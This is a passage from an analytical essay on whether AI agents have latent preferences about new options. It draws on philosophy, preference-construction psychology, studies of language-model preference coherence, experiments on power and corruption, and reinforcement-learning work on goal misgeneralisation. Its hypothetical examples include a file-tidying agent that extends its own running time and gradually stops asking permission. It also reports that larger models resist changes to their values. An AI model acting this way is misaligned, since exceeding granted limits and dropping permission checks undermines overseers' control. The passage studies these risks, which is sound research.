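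On the *dispositional* view, there is already a fact about what the agent would choose, even if nobody knows it. On the *constructive* view, the agent forms a preference when the choice arises, and that preference depends on how the choice is presented. On the *indeterminacy* view, an agent that lacks the concept of an option has no preference about it for an observer to discover.

### The case for an existing disposition

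The dispositional view suits a trained network, whose weights already determine how likely each response to a new option is. It can also account for the dead wire that becomes live when someone touches it, a case philosophers call *finkish* because the test itself creates or removes the disposition. David Lewis proposed in 1997 that a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the trigger to cause the response. Unlike the dead wire, a network has such a property, since its weights stay the same when an administrator grants a permission.

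What counts as the trigger is less clear for a language model. A glass only has to be struck, but a model encounters an option through text, and thousands of different texts could describe the same option. Suppose the file-tidying agent extends its running time in 2% of runs when the text mentions a session limit, and in 30% when the text warns that the job will stop unfinished. Both percentages describe the agent's dispositions, but they don't settle whether it prefers a longer running time.

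Saul Kripke raised a related problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the answer that agrees with what she meant before. Kripke denies that her disposition to say 125 settles this, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and what she would say may differ from the answer her own rule requires.

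This objection matters less to someone who only wants to predict an AI system, since a disposition to make mistakes also helps predict what the system will do. But it limits what we can infer from the result. If an agent has never changed the limits on any other program and then changes its own, it may have broken a rule against changing limits, or it may have followed a rule that only ever covered other programs. Its record fits both rules. Lewis thought that adding is a more natural thing to mean than "quadding", and that this helps make it the right interpretation. Thorstad's point about the albino snake is similar, because a rule against stealing every snake except albino ones is as contrived as quadding. Naturalness helps less with the agent's limits, since neither rule is obviously contrived.

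### Preferences that people build when asked

The best evidence for the constructive view comes from an experiment that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1973, in which gamblers at a Las Vegas casino played for their own money. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but when they named the price at which they would sell each one, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

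The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, while people who choose focus more on the chance of winning. Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made ranking to report, so they work one out using a method that depends on the question. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had earlier compared this view to that of a baseball umpire who says of balls and strikes that they "ain't nothing till I call them".

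Constructed preferences can still be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected the reversal before they looked for it, because they had already seen that prices and choices depend on different features of a bet. A defender of the dispositional view can accept all their data and say that the gamblers were disposed to choose one bet and to put a higher price on the other. The two sides disagree about whether the gamblers had a single ranking that one of the questions measured badly. If they had no such ranking, a developer testing for preferences like these would have no neutral way to word the test.

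### When the concept is missing

The indeterminacy view draws on philosophers who think an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson discussed a dog that loses sight of the cat it is chasing and barks up an oak tree. He doubted that the dog could believe the cat was in the tree, since a belief about trees requires many other beliefs, such as that they grow and burn. By this standard, an agent with no beliefs about its own running time can't have a preference about it.

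Lewis was more permissive. He argued in 1974 that, given the complete physical facts about a person, the best overall fit with general principles of rationality settles what that person believes and wants, as far as anything does. If a desire for money best explains everything the clerk does, that desire also covers the money in a safe he has never heard of. An interpreter can therefore credit an agent with a preference about an option it has never conceived of, provided the option falls under some category the agent already cares about. If the option falls under no such category, or under two that favour opposite choices, the interpretation may not settle what the agent prefers.

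L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) supports indeterminacy less than it first appears to. Paul argues that people cannot know what having a first child will be like for them, and that the experience may change what they care about, so they cannot decide rationally by comparing how the two lives would feel. But people can have a preference about an experience without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, may already be disposed to hate it. And if an experience changes what someone cares about, the resulting preferences are new rather than latent.

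Economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have worked out which beliefs and preferences a rational agent could keep when it becomes aware of something new. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, each with two possible consequences. It can distinguish four states of the world, one for each way of assigning a consequence to each action. If it discovers a third consequence, there are nine states. Under Karni and Vierø's rule of *reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the old states keep their relative probabilities. If their probabilities were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent gives the five new states a total of 0.2, they become 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The two old consequences also keep their ranking. But the agent's earlier preferences don't determine that total of 0.2 or where the new consequence ranks. Karni and Vierø's later model allows for an agent that suspects it has overlooked something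 and may be fearful or excited about it. This agent has a preference about the unknown in general but still none about the particular thing it later discovers.

Learning can also replace old concepts instead of adding new ones. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world, and may no longer be well defined once a better model replaces the old one. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep each customer's file on the right machine, and it learns that the storage system splits every file across dozens of machines. It could now count a file as being wherever most of its pieces are, or wherever the index that locates them is. These readings agree about every file as the agent previously understood it, but they can now require opposite actions. De Blanc argues that an agent has to resolve such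 a crisis before it can plan, and that it needs a well-defined procedure for doing so. An agent built with such a procedure already has a disposition about the new case. A neural network will always respond in some way, but its response may not be a sensible reading of the old goal.

### What the ants would want

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* gives the strongest example of preferences that may not exist. It imagines humans who serve ants the way people hope a superintelligent AI would serve humans, and tells the story through the humans' memoirs. In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they cannot help when the ants begin to die. In the second, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters to release there. In another, they may take only actions that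 ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

In the last memoir, the humans try to do what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree, and nobody can ask the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because the ants would have to be different to comprehend the possibility. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying mostly on its own view of what is good for them.

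The Council's difficulty would remain even if it knew everything about every ant. There are presumably many ways to change an ant so that it could understand relativity, and the resulting creatures might want different things. Nothing about actual ants shows which of these creatures the Council should consult. Some of these changes might preserve more of an ant's character than others, but it is hard to see how that character could favour one opinion about space travel over another.

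Conitzer writes about the preferences of the beings an AI serves, and only part of his point applies to the AI's own preferences. In his story, the ants never have to choose, because the humans choose for them. If the humans put an ant on the spaceship, it would do something, such as look for food, and someone with a perfect model of its nervous system could predict what. But we could not learn from this whether the ant wanted to travel at close to the speed of light. Similarly, an AI system given an option it could not comprehend would still behave in some particular way, but it might have no preference about that option.

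Today's language models are rarely in that position, though. An ant would need a different brain to understand the spaceship, but one sentence is enough to tell the file-tidying agent that it can extend its running time. Although the option has never come up in its work, the agent has already learnt from text what running time, money and passwords are, and what people and fictional machines have done to get them. The ants are a better model for options that only a later, more capable system could conceive of. Developers would usually create that system by further training or from scratch, so its preferences about those options need not have been latent in the earlier one.

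### Do language models have coherent preferences?

If language models ranked outcomes consistently, including outcomes they had never been able to bring about, that would support the dispositional view. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that large models mostly do. The researchers tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence, such as receiving a kayak, becoming chief technology officer of Google, or some AI systems becoming citizens of Japan. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders, usually repeating each question ten times, and then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome a mean utility and a variance.

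In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% expected from random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, while models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave it other kinds of power. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their own values, though Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

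Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the way questions were presented affected the preference rankings of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The rankings stayed similar across seven languages, typing errors, rephrased questions, different labels for the options, and long software logs placed before the question. The order of the options still affected some close choices, where a model would answer "A" whichever outcome came first. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't offer that answer, and averaging over both orders improved their predictions. But a deployed agent sees its options in only one order at a time, so for close choices the averaged ranking may be a poor guide to what the agent does on a particular occasion.

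They drew particular criticism for finding that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in the same eleven countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses" to the way researchers ask.

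The experiment is good evidence against treating the ten-to-one figure as GPT-4o's considered valuation of lives, but it doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. An agent may say it has no preference because it was trained to say so, and still lean one way when it has to choose, as it does when allocating a scarce medicine. The forced choices and the neutral answers are both facts about how GPT-4o behaves, and which is the better guide to a new situation depends on whether the agent can decline to choose.

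Khan and colleagues also tested five models on survey questions and found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. Option B received 4.3% of the answers in one version and 68.8% in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between sooner and later rewards across eight scenarios. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others hardly changed.

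Models' advice also depends on wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), describing the same risks as losses instead of gains changed the advice in 34.3% of comparisons, whereas repeating an identical question changed it in 7.1%. The change in description altered about 14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice and 57% of GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini was one of the two models whose rankings had stayed similar in Mazeika and colleagues' wording checks. A model can therefore give stable answers to short questions about outcomes but still change its advice about a risk when the wording changes.

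Not every such shift is irrational. The average model in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product after a cue about pleasure as after a cue about usefulness. Buying a special treat is arguably a reason to spend more. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account had a smaller effect on choices, but that effect is harder to justify.

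*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applies a stricter test of consistency. Seven open-weight models were asked about every pair from sets of 50 items, with four wordings and both orders. If a model picks a over b 90% of the time and b over c 60% of the time, a single ranking with equal random noise on every item implies that it picks a over c at least 90% of the time. A model that picks a over c only 65% of the time fails the test, even though its choices contain no cycle. Nearly every combination of model and task failed, and the inconsistency remained when the wording and order were fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

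Mazeika and colleagues' model can fit the 90-60-65 pattern because it lets the noise differ between outcomes, but it can't fit a true cycle like the one involving the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. Mixtures of rankings often predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. But the method also found several rankings of American cities by population, which is a question of fact rather than values, apparently because the models were confused about cities such as Denver. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

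Even an orderly ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Panels of other language models judged the entries without knowing the promised outcome. The judges preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome over one written for a low-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a direct appeal for effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work.

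This is a serious problem for treating the rankings as goals, although a goal might show in places other than writing quality. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives it. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), however, preferences from questionnaires did not carry over directly to strategic games, and *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found that the same model shows different values when it answers questions than when it acts.

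Together, the studies suggest that large models have orderly tendencies on average, including about outcomes they have never been able to choose, but that wording strongly affects many individual answers. This fits the constructive view better than the idea of a single hidden ranking.

### What each view leaves of the third premise

If the dispositional view is right, the third premise holds in its strong form. The tendency exists before the option does, and developers could in principle discover it by describing the option to the system in advance.

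The constructive view supports only the weaker claim that the system will have a tendency once the option opens. On this view, a test covers little more than the wording it used. Suppose developers describe the running-time option in standard terms and find that the agent extends its time in 0.1% of runs. In deployment, 2% of jobs include a description of the option that raises the rate to 30%. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 0.7%, seven times the rate in the test. Developers can reduce this risk by writing the permission notices themselves, but they don't control every document and message the agent will read.

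On the indeterminacy view, the strong form is false for any option the system has no concept of, and the system's clean record hides no preference about that option. The weaker form still holds, because a network with fixed weights will do something when the option appears, just as the ant would do something on the spaceship. A system without a preference may even be harder to manage. Redwood Research's proposal to pay AI systems for good conduct, for example, works only if they have preferences stable enough for developers to find a price. Otherwise, developers can only estimate how often the system will take the option, and they may have to repeat the estimate whenever the surrounding text changes.

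## Whether power changes people or reveals them

Suppose the clerk becomes manager of the office, and within a year he is padding his expenses and leaving his own work to the junior staff. On the *reveal* hypothesis, his selfishness was latent, and he would have done this at any time in the past ten years if he had been in charge. On the *change* hypothesis, he would once have run the office fairly, but being in charge made him more selfish.

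The *selection* hypothesis holds that selfish clerks push harder for promotion, so the average manager was more selfish than the average clerk even before getting the job. This alone can make power look corrupting. Suppose one clerk in ten would abuse authority, and those clerks are three times as likely as the others to be promoted. A quarter of managers will then abuse their authority, although the job changed none of them. If the company promoted clerks by lottery, only a tenth of managers would.

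### What an experiment would need

To separate the three hypotheses, an experimenter would have to measure people's character or conduct, give some of them power at random, and measure them again. Random assignment removes selection, because people who want power are no more likely to get it than anyone else. If the first measurement covers the right trait, it shows whether anyone could have identified in advance the people who later abused their power, as the reveal hypothesis predicts.

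The second measurement must involve a choice that the new power doesn't alter. If the new manager takes money from the safe, he may just be facing a bigger temptation than before. But if he has also started taking from the petty cash, which he left alone for ten years and his employer still checks just as closely, he has probably changed. The experimenter should take this measurement while the manager is still in charge, since the effect might wear off once he is back in his old job.

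### The power to punish and reward

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students act as supervisors in a simulated company. He told half of them that they could transfer workers and raise or cut their pay, while the other half could only use persuasion. According to MacLellan (2013), *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, the supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker (16%), while those without them relied on it every time.

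We can learn little about character from this comparison, because the second group could only use persuasion. Kipnis's findings about attitudes are more relevant. Supervisors with powers gave their workers lower ratings, and only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the others. Supervisors with powers were also much less likely to credit the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. That may have been reasonable, since a supervisor who has just offered a worker more money has reason to think the money made the difference. Each group also had only 14 people, so the gap over coffee comes to six people.

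MacLellan searched for a replication of Kipnis's study and asked a group of experts, including journal editors, but none of them knew of a published one. He then ran a pilot with seven students, four of whom had powers over pay and dismissal. Only one message in each group contained a threat, and he suggests that managers had come to find the open use of power less acceptable. But all four students with powers used them to offer their workers a two-dollar raise. Seven people are too few to confirm or overturn Kipnis's result.

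### Different people, different effects

If power reveals character, it should make some people behave better. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, compared communally oriented people, who attend to others' needs, with exchange-oriented people, who keep track of what they give and get. They expected communal people to associate power with responsibility and exchange-oriented people to associate it with self-interest.

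The researchers tested this in three studies using *primes*, which are cues that bring an idea to mind without drawing attention to it. The first study used words related to power, and the other two used features of the surroundings. In one task, participants divided work between themselves and absent others. Exchange-oriented participants left more of it to the others, while communal participants took on more themselves. The participants had been chosen by their scores on an orientation scale, so an earlier measurement did predict how they would divide the work.

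*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern for moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more self-interested behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. If a group had equal numbers of both and the effects were equally large, power would change everyone's behaviour but not the group's average.

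These results favour the reveal hypothesis, but DeCelles and colleagues' explanation also involves some change. They argue that feeling powerful affects moral awareness, which is whether people notice that a choice raises a moral question. On this account, a manager with a weak moral identity may keep the same values after his promotion but stop noticing when they apply.

Other researchers have also found that power does not necessarily make people selfish. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* reports that powerful members who identified strongly with their group felt more responsibility than powerless members. *When those who know do share* reports that power did not make people keep useful information to themselves, although the paper gives reasons to expect that it would.

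The weakness of priming is that it gives participants no actual power. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, criticise the rigour of much of this research, partly because participants may guess what the experimenter expects of them. Thinking about power can have different effects from having it. Mead and colleagues (2018) point out that recalling a time of power raised people's self-esteem in one experiment, whereas actual control over a group task did not raise it in others. Some well-known priming results in social psychology have failed to replicate, which is another reason to give more weight to experiments in which people control something real.

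### Leaders with more followers and more options

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real control over other people's money. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders at random, some with one follower and others with three. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how much the leader and the followers would earn. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. A leader could give up 10 points to bring everyone to 210, or take 50 extra points and reduce the followers' combined earnings by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points and reduce the followers' combined earnings by 180.

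| Followers | Options | Most a leader could gain | Cost to each follower | Leaders making a selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 60 | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 150 | 180 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 150 | 60 | 78% |

By a statistical model's estimates, the fourth option raised the share of selfish choices from 39% to 59% among leaders with one follower. About one in five of these leaders would therefore have chosen selfishly with four options but not with three. In the lost-wallet experiment, by contrast, people became more honest when more money was at stake.

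Bendahan and colleagues explain their result with a version of the change hypothesis. In their model, a leader gains the same satisfaction from every extra point and suffers the same discomfort for every point she takes beyond what people consider fair. If her discomfort per point stayed the same, the fourth option would not tempt a leader who had found the first 50 unfair points not worth taking, because she would think the same of the next 100. They therefore assume that power reduces the discomfort.

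But the discomfort may not grow with the amount. Suppose that breaking the norm bothers a leader as much as losing 100 points would, however far she goes. She would then turn down 50 extra points but accept 150, though her character would be the same in both cases. Adding followers also changed the choice, because three followers lost 20 points each, whereas a single follower lost 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person. The experiment therefore rules out selection but doesn't show whether power changed the leaders or revealed what they were already like.

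### The same leaders before and after

The second experiment comes closer to the ideal design. Bendahan and colleagues measured students' honesty with a personality questionnaire seven weeks before the game, and took saliva samples to measure testosterone three weeks before it. Just before the game, they asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% said the leader should choose the selfish option, and the researchers told all the participants this result.

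The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. They all started with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third they also got a very selfish fourth option. The other 96 kept one follower and the original three options throughout. Leaders earned $59 on average, a large amount for this kind of experiment.

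Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. The chance stayed between 13% and 15% for the other leaders, so practice and boredom can't explain the rise. Most of the increase came with the fourth option, and the increase after the extra followers arrived had only borderline statistical significance.

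Leaders' earlier statements gave little indication of whether they would later choose selfishly. Of the 67 leaders who gained power and had not called the selfish option responsible, only 13 avoided it throughout the last two stages. Of the 94 leaders who had also not called it responsible but had no extra power, 44 avoided it.

Bendahan and colleagues found that honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but they found no sign that honesty protected leaders from the effect of power. This counts against a simple version of the reveal hypothesis, in which power just gives dishonest people the chance to act selfishly. The evidence is limited, however, because only 72 leaders gained power. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that one standard deviation more honesty could have reduced the effect of power by almost a third without the study detecting it.

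Testosterone, measured beforehand, did predict who would respond most to power. Power increased the growth in selfish choices more than twice as much for leaders one standard deviation above average testosterone as for those one standard deviation below. But an employer wouldn't think of testosterone as a measure of character. The researchers controlled for sex, but testosterone and sex are strongly correlated and the sample was modest, so this result needs replication.

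Bendahan and colleagues did not measure honesty a second time or return the powerful leaders to the original choice. They suggest a better design, in which a leader's options stay the same in one relationship while she gains followers and options elsewhere. If she then became more selfish in that relationship, a larger temptation could not explain the change.

Mead and colleagues tested more directly whether power changes people. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best score for leadership. They then made half the participants "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and gave the other half equal control. They measured narcissism with a standard questionnaire and concluded that power had increased it. Everyone heard the same praise, so it can't account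 for the difference between the two groups.

This is the strongest support here for the change hypothesis, since the trait itself seems to have changed after people gained real power. But narcissism questionnaires measure how people see their own importance and authority, and someone who has just become a boss does have more authority. A score from a short experiment also can't show whether a person would still feel entitled after giving up the role.

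### Who ends up in charge

In most workplaces, personality affects who gains power, and random assignment deliberately removes that effect. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than social power did, and notes that dominance also helps people acquire power. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review that mostly argues that power changes people, reports that people with a stronger need for power tend to be more narcissistic. A company's managers may therefore be domineering more because of how it promotes people than because of how the job changed them.

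Selection can also affect an experiment before the experimenter assigns any roles. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly made some students guards and others prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and he ended the experiment after six days because of how the guards treated the prisoners. Because he assigned the roles randomly, the guards probably didn't start out crueller than the prisoners. But Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* points out that this small group of young men can't have covered the full range of human personality, so the results may not hold for other people.

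Less experimental evidence comes from real workplaces. An LSE blog post describes a field experiment in which, on five of ten working days, 108 managers and leaders did an exercise meant to make them feel powerful. Comparing the same managers on different days removes selection. However, a brief feeling of power may have little in common with the effect of ten years in charge, and only a study that followed people from well before a promotion to long after it could measure the long-term effect.

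### Whether earlier measurement could give a warning

If power only reveals what people are like, an employer could in principle identify a bad manager before promoting him by measuring the right trait. If power changes people, an honesty test could be accurate when a clerk takes it and still mislead his employer about how he will behave as a manager. She could then only estimate the risk from how earlier promotions turned out, or look for signs that he is easily changed. The experiments suggest that both processes occur, so they don't justify relying on an honesty test alone.

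Selection also affects which AI systems gain power, even if no system seeks it, because developers tend to give more access to systems that have performed well. If developers compare ten AI support agents and promote the one that closes the most tickets, they may be picking the agent most willing to cut corners.

Power has fewer ways to change an AI system whose weights stay fixed while it works, but the system may respond to notes it saved in earlier sessions. Suppose the file-tidying agent is now allowed to extend its own running time, and at first it asks a person before each extension. People always agree, and the agent records this in its notes. After two months it describes asking as a formality in those notes, and it stops asking. In one sense the agent was always disposed to do this, since the same weights would have responded the same way to the same notes on the first day. But a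 test with empty notes would have missed that disposition. Developers may also keep training the system on its recent work, in which case its weights would differ from those tested earlier.

Unlike an employer, a developer can test these possibilities by comparing the current system with a copy saved before it gained the permission. If the old copy, run with empty notes, also extends its running time without asking, the disposition was latent and an earlier test could have found it. If the old copy does so only when given the new notes, the agent's experience made the difference. If only the retrained system does it, the later training is probably the cause.

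## How trained agents respond to options absent from training

Developers can compare an agent with a saved copy to learn where a disposition came from, but only after someone has offered the agent the new option. Before then, they would have to predict its response from how they trained it. Whether they can depends partly on how the agent's network represents actions, because some designs cannot respond to a new action.

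### Scoring an action the agent has never taken

In many reinforcement-learning agents, the policy network has one output for each action. An agent that moves around a maze in four directions has four outputs, whose values set the probability of each move. If its designers later let it jump over walls, the network has no output for jumping, so the agent never jumps. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, note that designers could leave the new action out, but the agent would then miss any gain from jumping. If they add a fifth output, the weights for that output usually start at random and reflect nothing the agent has learnt. An agent like this has no latent preference about jumping, so the strong form of the third premise is false for it.

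An agent can respond to a new action straight away if its network takes a description of the action as input. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) built such agents in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a physics puzzle, the agent places tools, such as ramps or fans, to guide a ball to a target. For each tool, the researchers recorded how a test ball moved when it hit the tool from various directions and at various speeds. One network compressed these recordings into a short list of numbers. The policy network combined this list with the current state of the puzzle to score the tool, and the logit formula from the BART forecast turned the scores into probabilities.

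Suppose the network scores two familiar tools at 2 and 1, so the agent picks the first 73% of the time. If someone adds a tool that the agent has never used and the network scores it at 3, the agent picks the new tool 67% of the time, a tendency that was already in the weights before anyone built the tool.

The puzzle had 2,111 tools, about half of them for training. The agents could often solve it with tools they had never used, but their success rate fell gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones. Agents that had trained with trampolines and cannons did reasonably well with fans and conveyor belts, though their performance dropped more from its training level. Sometimes the network misjudged which way a belt would push the ball. An ordinary agent with one output per tool needed more than a million steps of further training to do as well with a new set.

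Chandak and colleagues' agents learn about new actions by trying them. Part of the network learns to predict which action caused each change in the agent's surroundings. This places actions with similar effects close together, so the policy can treat a new action much like its neighbours. The method depends on new actions resembling old ones, and Chandak and colleagues do not expect it to work well when, for example, a recommendation system gains tutorials on entirely new topics. The BART forecasters made a similar assumption when they treated a railway as a new mixture of familiar attributes.

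### Which goal carries over

Both groups measured how well agents used new means to reach a fixed goal. New situations can also show that an agent learnt a different goal from the one its designers intended. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* if the agent pursues the unintended goal competently.

The best-known example is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When Di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent tended to miss it and run to the end.

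More varied training reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

It can be hard to tell from a success rate which goal an agent has learnt. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it wanted the coin. Similarly, to interpret how often an agent takes a new option, developers need to know how often it would do so by accident.

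### Choosing between objects in a maze

The CoinRun experiments compared two goals that fit one kind of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied a much wider range of training histories and tried to predict the preferences each would produce.

Brown and Young trained small networks to walk through mazes to a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Twelve agents each learnt to reach one object, chosen from three colours and four shapes. Copies of these agents then had a second stage of training with a red or black object as the goal, which produced 96 more agents. Each training maze contained only one object, so none of the 108 agents had ever had to choose between two.

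Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran each agent in 100 mazes per pair. An agent trained only on red crosses had never encountered either object in 253 of the pairs.

Nothing in training had rewarded one choice between two objects over another, so the agents might have chosen haphazardly. To find out, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. It gives each object a score V and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

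1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means a 64% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 400 means 91%. They also scored the outcome of reaching neither object within 200 steps. The fit reduces an agent's choices in 276 pairs to one score per object, which works only if the choices are consistent in the strict sense that Chawla and colleagues tested in language models.

They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These agents therefore had fairly orderly preferences about objects that had never appeared in their training, which supports the dispositional view.

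But the scores can only predict choices between objects the agent has already chosen among. Each object appears in 23 of the pairs, so the data used for fitting would usually include about 17 of its pairings. To predict what an agent will do with an object nobody has offered it, an observer needs other evidence, such as the agent's training.

### How training history shaped the preferences

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both had learnt to reach a single red object, and nothing in their training indicated that one would choose mainly by shape and the other by colour. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were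 also black.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded it for either.

When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could stop the agent from learning much about the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did, because redness was already enough to lead it to the new goal. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". For example, an animal that has learnt to expect food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light. Reversing the two training stages could therefore considerably change the agent's final preferences.

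### Predicting preferences before the test

Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. An object's value v is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that depend on its colour and shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the method predicts that the agent will reach it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v).

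The method then simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers to make reaching the goal more likely, until the goal's value levels off at about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching it. A second stage of training starts from the resulting numbers. In a maze with two objects, the chances of reaching the first object, the second object, and neither are in the ratio e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1, where v₁ and v₂ are the objects' values.

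A table of weights, the same for every agent, controls how strongly training affects each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. Brown and Young estimated it from the choices of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. With their estimates, the method gives these values for two training histories:

| Object | Trained on red crosses only | Trained on blue diamonds, then red crosses |
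|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.57 | 2.21 |
| Blue diamond | −1.80 | 1.17 |
| Red ring | −1.34 | −1.58 |

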